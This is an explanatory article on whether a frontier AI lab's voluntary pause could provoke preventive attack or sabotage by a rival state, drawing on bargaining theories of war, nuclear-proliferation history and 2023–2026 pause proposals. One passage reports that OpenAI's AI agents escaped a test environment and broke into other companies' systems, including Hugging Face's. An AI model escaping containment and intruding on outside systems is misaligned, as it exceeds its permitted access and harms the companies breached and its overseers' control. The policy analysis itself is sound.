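# Would a Frontier AI Lab's Voluntary Pause Invite Preventive Attack by Rivals?

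## What a pause and a preventive attack are

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes propose pausing part of their work so that safety research, security and law can catch up. Most of the debate about such pauses concerns whether they would do any good, and a less familiar worry is how a foreign government would react. Suppose that a company in the United States believes it is a few months from a system that would give its country a lasting lead over every other, and that it voluntarily pauses because it doubts it could control the system. A rival state, most plausibly China, has watched the work for years. Its leaders see that the program is nearly finished and could restart at any time, and they cannot check the company's reasons for pausing. The pause might reassure them, or they might decide that this is the time to destroy the program.

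### What a rival would be attacking

A company like this is a *frontier lab*, one that develops the most capable AI models of its time, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Its main assets are trained models and data centers. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, the *model weights*, which training has adjusted until the model does useful work. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but running it or training a better one requires data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. A missile could destroy a data center without affecting copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and a thief could copy the weights without damaging anything.

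Labs cannot count on keeping the weights from a determined state. The security standard "SL5" is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. The research institute RAND concluded that SL5 is "currently not possible", in a report that Anthropic (2026) cited when explaining a change to its safety policy. The level below, SL4, would protect against theft by states, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. They note that Anthropic now recommends SL4 to the whole industry and no longer promises to reach it alone.

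The prospect of a *decisive strategic advantage* would make such an asset worth a war. This is a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on every other state and keep that position. People who expect such a lead usually think it will come from automated research, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation arrives sooner than the last, and a lead of months grows until nobody can close it. The end point of this process, when a system can design and build its own successor, is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, describes one marker on the way there, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It also lists rapid disruption of the global balance of power among the dangers of automated research. It is uncertain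 whether any lead in AI would be decisive, but a much smaller advantage could still frighten a rival government.

### Kinds of attack

A *preventive attack* is force that a state uses to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. A *preemptive attack* is force used against a rival that the attacker believes is about to strike. The Royal Australian Air Force defines the two terms similarly. The standard example of preemption is Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War, and that of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility. International lawyers generally accept preemption as self-defense but reject prevention, which gives governments a motive to call preventive attacks preemptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" to cover strikes on threats that were not yet imminent, and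 the invasion of Iraq that followed was preventive. A lab that has stopped training is not about to attack anyone, so a strike on it would be preventive almost by definition.

A preventive attack can take the form of *sabotage*, which is covert or deniable damage to a program, by cyber or physical means, short of open military attack. Examples include corrupting a training run or setting fire to a substation. Under one proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. Stealing a model's weights differs from sabotage because it narrows the thief's gap with the lab without slowing the lab's work. Ordinary espionage only gathers information. A single break-in can serve all these purposes, and a lab that finds an intruder in its network may not know for some time which one the intruder is pursuing.

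The distinction still matters for a lab that pauses. A rival state presumably spies on the lab already and would gladly steal from it whether or not it paused. Anyone who argues that a pause invites attack needs to explain why it would move that state from spying and theft to sabotage or open attack.

### Kinds of pause

A pause can stop much or little of a lab's work. A lab can withhold a finished model from the public while its own staff continue to use it. It can halt large training runs, which produce new models, but keep improving its methods with the models it has. It can switch off the AI systems that do its research, which would disrupt its work more than it once would have. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May. Or a lab can end all work on capabilities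 and continue only safety research.

A foreign intelligence service might struggle to tell these kinds of pause apart, yet they leave its government in very different positions. A lab that withholds a release hides its strongest model without necessarily slowing work on the next one, so a rival could reasonably decide that this isn't a pause. Even after the most complete pause, the lab would still have its model weights, chips and staff.

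The risk also depends on who pauses. One lab can pause without waiting for others, but Anthropic conceded that this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint halt. If a second American lab is only a few weeks behind, a rival state still faces an active American program, and the lab that paused would be an odd target. The case for worrying about an attack is strongest when the pausing lab is far ahead of both the rival and other American labs.

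Several labs could also stop together. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The labs then investigate and fix the problem, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

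American competition law is an obstacle to a formal agreement among labs to pause. Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat such an agreement as a pact among competitors to restrict output, which is illegal whatever its justification. The features that would make the pause credible, such as notification duties and penalties for defectors, would also be evidence of an agreement. A government could remove this obstacle by ordering the pause itself, since firms that obey a statute are not conspiring, but Felstead saw no sign of such a statute.

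### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

The first proposal to reach a wide public came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter to all AI labs. The proposed pause was narrower than many readers supposed. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes it as six months without training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, during which other AI research and products already on sale could continue. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify but did not suggest how to verify it.

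No lab paused. Felstead attributes this to mistrust, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much, so nobody would have known what to do with the time.

Anthropic came closest to a standing promise. In the first version of its scaling policy, in September 2023, it promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. The promise was never as firm as it sounded because, as Williams and Freund point out, it had an escape clause. At first, the clause let the company loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version of the policy widened the clause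 to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark that appears in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report another reason, that a pledge to halt at a threshold gave the company a motive never to declare that a model had reached one.

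Less than four months later, in an essay of June 4, Anthropic asked for a different kind of pause. The essay gave evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The length of software tasks that models could finish on their own was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. When asked to make AI training code run faster, Claude had achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily stopping frontier development, and expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. It would also need rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The essay acknowledged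 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever cheats could inherit the lead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) was skeptical of the appeal and drew attention to Anthropic's reported filing for a stock market listing a few days earlier.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A week later employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, a little under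 half from Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

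Amodei's own plan followed in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported it on September 12. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
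2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Pacing slows the rate at which capabilities improve. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety work without giving up the American lead. A reader in Beijing would conclude that the front-runner intended to keep its lead, so pacing is a poor test of how a rival would respond to an actual halt.

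A real stop remains possible, though. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed that AI can be built safely. He remarked in passing that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is close to the case of the American lab above, in which a leading developer stops late, and perhaps alone, because it is alarmed by its own work.

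### From catching up to attacking

The usual objection to a pause is that a rival would use the time to catch up. Axios described a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. Nolan, reporting on the employee statement, mentioned a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pledge was similar.

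The fear that a rival would attack during a pause is hard to reconcile with the fear that it would catch up. A rival can catch up by continuing its existing work, while an attack would risk war with the United States. A government that expects to catch up during the pause therefore has little reason to attack. Anyone who fears an attack has to explain why the rival would not use the time to catch up instead, perhaps because it is too far behind or expects the pause to be short.

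AI has no record of its own that could settle the question, so the natural comparison is nuclear programs, the main case in which states attacked a rival's strategic technology before it was finished. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. The cases in which a state considered an attack but did not carry it out are as useful as the attacks themselves, because they can help show why some governments held back.

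People inside the labs also compare AI to nuclear weapons. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement on missiles, as evidence that states can verify limits on a complex technology, though it admits that such regimes took decades to build. The comparison is strained, partly because bombing can destroy a reactor but not every copy of a file. It is also strained because the targets in Fuhrmann's count were countries without nuclear weapons, while the lab in question is in a country with thousands of them.

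## Why a state attacks before its rival finishes

A government that fears a rival's program could try to buy the rival off instead of attacking. Because war harms both sides, in principle some settlement should suit both better than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that any theory of war between rational governments must explain why they fail to reach such a settlement. His answer and later work indicate what a would-be attacker ought to care about, and so what to look for in the nuclear cases.

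### The settlement both sides would prefer

In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. They can keep the money if they agree on a split. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

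More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states cA and cB, as fractions of the value of what they dispute. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. A costlier war widens this range. Fearon also assumes that the states can divide the stakes finely. He thinks they usually can, since governments can add side payments or link one issue to another.

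Rational governments can still fail to reach a settlement because each knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to lie about them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army would perform. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining its war plan would have helped Russia defeat the plan. A lab that wants to prove it has paused faces a similar problem, because the most convincing evidence may also help an attacker.

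Better information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Two states can go to war even when they understand each other perfectly, and the usual explanation of preventive war starts from that case.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

A state has a *commitment problem* when it cannot bind itself now not to exploit power it will gain later. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war gets its way from then on. The rising state's chance of winning rises from p1 today to p2 from the next period onward. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state will accept without fighting, and both states know this in advance.

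The rising state would like to avoid a war while it is weak. The most it can offer today is everything in dispute today, and that may not make up for what the declining state expects to lose later. The declining state attacks when

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

where cB is its cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one. Roughly, it attacks when its expected decline is too large for the cost of war to deter it.

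The declining state in this model, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. It does not fear a later attack, and neither side misjudges the other's strength or motives. An American lab's assurance that it wants only safety would therefore not address much of what worries Chinese leaders. They could believe the lab, expect no American attack, and still dread bargaining over trade or territory with a country that held a decisive lead in AI.

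Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have willingly promised restraint in exchange for not being attacked, but once stronger, it would have had a strong incentive to break the promise. Fearon doesn't claim that this logic alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and their fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

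Powell showed that the same mechanism explains several other kinds of conflict, including civil wars and coups. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits. Either can use force to lock in a share of it, though force destroys part of the stream. To avoid a fight, the side that is weak now has to promise the strong one at least what it could lock in today. But nobody will believe a promise by the weak side to accept less tomorrow than it could then take by force. Bargaining breaks down when

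δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides can each secure by force, and B is the value of the whole stream. The left-hand side of the inequality measures how much the rising side gains in one period. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two save between them by not fighting. War follows if the shift in power is larger than the saving.

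For very patient states, this condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide benefits worth 100 a year, that war would destroy a tenth of them, and that the rising state's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 70 percent next year. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of getting 90 a year, which is worth 63 a year. If it waits, it gets at most 100 this year and 37 in each later year, because the rising state could by then expect 63 a year from a war and would not accept less. Over ten years, fighting is worth 630 and waiting at most 433. Both states would do better with a permanent split of 68 to 32 than with a war today, but the rising state would abandon the split after a year.

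Under this formula, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, attacking is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. The expected damage, above all from nuclear retaliation, therefore matters as much as the size of the AI lead.

Speed also matters, because Powell's condition concerns the shift in power within a single period. If a rise is spread over many periods, the shift may never exceed the surplus in any of them. This argument supports pacing, which spreads out the rise, more than it supports a pause. The lab's progress shifts no power during a real pause, but the jump after a restart could be as large as before.

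Fearon thought a rising state could avoid a preventive war by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, which weakened the motive for a preventive war. A lab could do something comparable by sharing its models or dismantling its data centers. A pause alone would only postpone the shift in power, because the lab would keep the means to produce it.

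Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, applied this reasoning to the prospect of an American lead in powerful AI. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival, and they identify two difficulties:

- A penalty that would keep the United States to its word today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger.
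- Officials change, and so do their aims, so even a government that sincerely means to show restraint cannot vouch for its successors.

Keeping the lab formally separate from the government may not help much. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

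Still, Patell and Guest doubt that the real situation is as stark as in the models. A rival may be unsure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy its adversaries. Each of these doubts reduces the reassurance the rival needs. The reassurance also only has to last until the rival catches up or gains some other advantage.

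Powell described a separate cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterrence is expensive, and a state may prefer to fight if a war would cost less than deterring a rival indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower considered this about the Soviet Union, writing to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States never launched that war, but the reasoning could apply to a long pause that might end at any time, because a rival would have to keep spying on the lab, racing to catch up and preparing sabotage for as long as the pause lasted.

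### When the watcher cannot see the program

In the models of preventive war discussed so far, both states know how power will shift, but secret programs are harder to judge. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons, whereas earlier theory concentrated on shifts from economic growth. Rivals can also deter a state from making such an investment.

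If a state can see perfectly whether its rival is investing in arms, the threat of preventive war deters the investment, and the two remain at peace. If the investment can stay hidden, the rival may be tempted to finish in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the first state may strike without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. One explanation is that an effective threat deters most states that would otherwise arm, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are not arming. Their case study is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

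In this model, a rival that can't confirm a lab's halt may attack because it fears a secret program, even if the lab has really stopped. The model also supports openness, because a rival that can see the decision to stop has no such fear to act on.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can invest in nuclear weapons and a second state that watches it. The weapons program has two stages. In each period of investment, it may advance from the first stage to the second, or from the second to a finished weapon. The second state's intelligence is imperfect, so it only sometimes receives a signal that shows which stage the program has reached.

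Bas and Coe's appendix describes how the watcher decides when to attack if the two states have no deal. The watcher resets its estimate of the danger to zero when a signal shows that the program is still in the first stage. In the paper's main case, it attacks immediately if a signal shows that the program has reached the second stage. A period without a signal raises the estimate, and once the estimate is high enough, the watcher attacks without confirmation.

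Silence can quickly become alarming. If, to use invented numbers, the program has a 20 percent chance of completing each of its two stages in any period, the watcher's estimate that it is in the second stage rises to 50 percent after five silent periods and 67 percent after ten. The estimate stays much lower if the last stage is fast. With a 10 percent chance of leaving the first stage and a 50 percent chance of finishing the second, it never rises above 11 percent, because a program that had reached the second stage would probably have finished already. People who expect automated research to speed up AI sharply in effect expect a fast last stage. A watcher facing one would get little warning from the passage of time, and would have little time to act on any warning it did get.

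In the model, three outcomes can arise even when the costs of war and the value of the weapon stay the same: a program may finish by surprise, a crisis over suspected progress may flare up and subside, or the watching state may fight a war over progress that never happened. In the historical record, Bas and Coe found that a program's progress, and the intelligence estimates of it, explained the character and outcome of most dealings between states seeking the bomb and their potential attackers. They present this as contrary to earlier studies. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) contains an earlier version of the model, in which chance plays a large part because much depends on when a program advances and when the other state finds out. Coe wanted to explain why American dealings with Iraq, North Korea and Iran dragged on through repeated crises.

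In Bas and Coe's model, slowing nuclear programs or monitoring them better may encourage proliferation. Better monitoring could do this by letting a rival wait longer before attacking, which would make the early stages of a program safer for the state running it. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of their paper, also lists sabotage and the ability to attack as measures that can backfire.

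A pausing lab would want a rival to believe that its program has stopped, but in the model a program never stops voluntarily without a deal. The suspected state always invests when it can, so the state watching it never takes silence as a sign of a pause. A real government would allow for that possibility, and how much silence reassured it would depend on how much it already trusted the lab.

In later work on agreements to end nuclear programs, Bas and Coe found that deals tend to come when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success, and seldom in between. A late deal has to offer more to the state giving up its program, and it is enforced by the threat of immediate conflict, whereas sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one. By this logic, a rival would be willing to offer a lab's government large concessions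 to halt the lab when it is close to a decisive capability. A lab that halts on its own gets nothing in return, and there are no agreed terms for judging whether it has kept its word.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* challenges the assumption that states know in advance how power will shift. They have to estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. When the model includes that uncertainty, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than earlier models predict. The reduction may be large for AI, because there is little record from which to estimate how much power the next system would confer.

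### An invented example

A small example shows how these considerations interact. All its numbers are invented, and none of them is an estimate for a real lab or government. A rival state, the watcher, has to decide whether to attack a lab now. Four quantities enter its decision:

- s is the chance that the attack works.
- q is the chance that the lab finishes, or becomes immune to attack, before the watcher's next opportunity. In other words, it is the chance that the *window of vulnerability*, the period in which an attack can still stop the program, closes in the meantime.
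- L is the watcher's loss if the window closes.
- c is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

If the watcher holds back, its expected loss is q × L. If it attacks, it pays c for certain and still faces the original danger whenever the attack fails, which adds (1 − s) × q × L. Attacking is therefore the cheaper choice when

s × q × L > c

Let L be 100, s be 0.6 and c be 10. The watcher then attacks if q is above 10/60, or about 0.167. If q is 0.30 while the lab is racing ahead, an attack would save the watcher an expected 18 and lose it 10, so it attacks. If q falls to 0.05 during a real pause, an attack would save only 3, so the watcher holds back.

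The watcher doesn't know whether the lab has really paused, because the announcement might be a cover for continued work. If it thinks the pause is real with probability t, its overall estimate of q is 0.05t + 0.30(1 − t). This falls below 0.167, the threshold for an attack, only when t is above about 0.53. If t is lower, the watcher attacks even though the lab may well have stopped.

If the lab opens itself to inspection, inspectors and anyone who reads their reports learn where its computers are and how the site works, and s rises to 0.8. The threshold for q falls to 0.125, and the trust required to prevent an attack rises to 70 percent. This tension between openness and security is familiar in arms control. Inspections can still make the lab safer if they persuade the watcher enough. Suppose the watcher's trust was 50 percent before the inspections. If they raise it only to 60 percent,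 the expected gain from attacking rises from 10.5 to 12, which makes an attack more attractive. If they raise it to 90 percent, the gain falls to 6, which is too low to justify an attack.

Fear of retaliation can deter an attack even when the watcher doesn't trust the pause. With s back at 0.6 and c raised to 60, an attack would save the watcher only 60 even if it were certain that the lab was about to finish. That is no more than it would lose by attacking, so it never gains from an attack. But if the watcher thinks the lead would be decisive and raises its estimate of the loss to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.10. It then holds back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the pause is real.

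| Situation | s | c | L | Watcher attacks if q is above | Trust needed to prevent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 10 | 100 | 0.167 | 53% |
| Lab opens to inspection | 0.8 | 10 | 100 | 0.125 | 70% |
| Severe retaliation | 0.6 | 60 | 100 | never | none |
| Severe retaliation, decisive loss | 0.6 | 60 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 80% |

A lab's explanation for its pause could change these numbers. If the lab says it stopped because its next system would be too powerful to control, it gives the watcher a reason to raise L.

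The rest of the lab's conduct can push q, s and c in different directions. Halting training lowers q. Admitting inspectors may raise s. Using the pause to harden data centers and move copies of the weights to protected sites would lower s later, but it would raise q now because the lab would be out of reach sooner. If the watcher put q at 0.20, it would attack in the starting case even if it fully believed that training had stopped. The pause could raise c if other governments condemned an attack on a lab that had stopped for safety's sake, or lower it if Washington were less willing to fight over an idle data center than over a working one.

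The example leaves out everything after the next opportunity. A lab that doesn't finish by then may finish later, which strengthens the case for attacking now. But a watcher that waits delays the losses of war and may learn that it doesn't need to attack, which is why the watcher in Bas and Coe's model holds off until completion seems imminent. The inequality leaves out these benefits of waiting, along with the chance that the watcher will catch up, that the two governments will strike a deal, or that an attack will destroy a data center while the lab's work continues elsewhere.

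It also assumes that the watcher's estimates respond sensibly to evidence. Fearon knew of no clear case in which an adversary's firmness in a crisis led leaders to conclude that they were less likely to win a war, although they often revised their view of the adversary's willingness to fight. If governments are as slow to revise their view of what a rival lab can do, a pause could lower the real q well before it lowered the watcher's estimate of q.

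## The case that a pause exposes a lab and the case that it protects it

Chinese leaders who saw an American lab stop just short of a decisive capability might want to destroy the program while they still could. Or they might conclude that the Americans were no longer trying to finish first, which would remove the reason to attack. Writers on AI and international security have made arguments that support both readings, though they were seldom writing about a lab that pauses.

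### How a pause could invite attack

No prominent author seems to argue outright that a pause would draw an attack. The argument is a reconstruction from writers who each defend a part of it, and it has four premises:

1. By stopping on safety grounds, a lab reveals that a dangerous capability is near.
2. The lab keeps its weights, chips and staff, so it can resume work within days.
3. The pause lengthens the time in which the program is nearly finished but not yet protected.
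4. Rivals cannot tell a real halt from secret work.

A rival that accepted all four would think the danger was close and would not go away with waiting, while the pause gave the rival extra time to strike.

OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in suggests what a rival might learn from one. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the company then released GPT-6 Astra in early September, amid talk of a "generational leap" toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". An analyst in Beijing could take this as evidence from insiders that American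 labs were close to a major advance.

However, a pause is weak evidence that a lab has a system the American military could use. The lab may have stopped because the system is hard to control, and a system that its own developers cannot control is not yet much use to the military. It could still frighten China because it might do harm anywhere. A rival with good spies would also learn little from the announcement, because it would already know how far the lab had got. The announcement would matter most to a rival that had underestimated the lab.

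The lab could restart quickly, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and can resume a halted run where it stopped. A rival might also expect Washington to order the restart. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine an American government on the verge of building superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks). The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about national survival, it goes ahead despite the danger to humanity. A Chinese analyst who attributed these beliefs to Washington would not expect a pause to last.

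But a lab that resumes work still has to finish it. If six months of work remained, the rival would still have six months to attack, provided it noticed the restart.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether delay is dangerous. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's reasoning counts against a long, secretive pause, but less against an open one, which could supply the transparency she wants from a race.

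In an influential 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a race with only a narrow lead as volatile. He wanted the United States to keep a wide lead so that it would have time for some caution. A lab that pauses out of caution shrinks its lead, and may end up in the narrow race he feared.

The total risk of an attack depends on how long a rival has to carry one out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab is three months from finishing, and a rival has a 5 percent chance of attacking in each month until then. If the lab carries on, the total risk is about 14 percent. If it first pauses for a year and the monthly risk stays the same, the total rises to 54 percent. Even if the risk falls to 1 percent a month during the pause, the total is 24 percent, because the lab still has to get through its last three months afterward. The total falls back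 to about 14 percent only if the monthly risk stays at 1 percent through those last three months.

A pause might also weaken the lab's defenses. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* likens a pause to unilateral disarmament and argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools when cyberattacks are already commonplace. The article is about hacking in general and does not discuss preventive attack. Still, a lab that shelved its best model could no longer use it to find holes in its own network. The lab could avoid this by pausing only further development and continuing to use the model for defense.

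The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* supports the claim that rivals cannot recognize a real halt. It argues that research leading to superintelligence can look exactly like safety research or work on narrow AI until it crosses a critical threshold. A state therefore cannot reliably estimate the chance that its rival is cheating, and has to compare worst cases. It may fall permanently under the rival's power if it pauses while the rival cheats, whereas the penalty for being caught cheating is survivable.

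In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that states could make a pause verifiable by not building giant data centers or the most advanced chip factories, and that a cheater would also lose if it lost control of the resulting system. The author replied that the critical threshold is a level of capability, which a limit on computing power might not capture.

The essay includes military strikes among the penalties for a state caught *breaking* a pause. Its argument gives a rival reason to suspect a lab that claims to have stopped, and perhaps to strike on that suspicion, but it does not suggest that anyone would attack a lab they believed had stopped.

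### Washington's own plans

These fears lead to an attack only if governments are willing to consider force. The clearest evidence that they might comes from a Washington think tank, though it concerns American action against China rather than the reverse. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, divides the competition between the two countries into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. Stokes recommends that US officials rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI program to learn when and how they would act. He also wants the US government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

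The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026) relayed a newspaper account of the proposal in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*. Stokes's options ranged from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centers that train and run Chinese AGI. At an online event, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence would justify such action. The military analyst William Hartung replied that it would be extremely reckless to attack data centers over uses that might never come about.

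*Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that Stokes himself called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. That caution is easy to miss in the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and the Chinese site's headline called the idea extremely reckless. An official in Beijing who read only the coverage could reasonably wonder whether China needed similar plans.

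A lab that paused late would keep its country in the second phase for longer, and this is the closest the report comes to supporting the exposure argument. But the report also says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. It adds that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival, in which case a rival might never identify the moment to strike.

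*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* also argues that China might, in extreme circumstances, strike first if it believed the United States was about to develop decisive AI. Like most warnings of attacks on AI programs, this one concerns an American effort to win a race, and it is not obvious that such warnings apply to a program that has stopped.

### Why stopping could remove the motive

If a rival would attack because it feared losing the race, an American decision to stop racing ought to make waiting safer for that rival. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this claim. It asks American readers to imagine that China is ahead. China's public models are about six months better than America's, informants report far superior ones in development, and Beijing refuses to discuss limits. Congress slowly comes to accept an ultimatum that China must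 stop or face a nuclear strike. The essay argues that Beijing would reason the same way about an American lead. It concludes that credible American steps toward a moratorium would remove the threat of preventive strikes "by proving that American ASI [artificial superintelligence] is not in development".

The word "proving" presupposes that secret work can be ruled out. The essay is also about a global moratorium led by the American government, with an international agency to monitor it and probably a nuclear threat to enforce it, which is much more than a single lab could offer.

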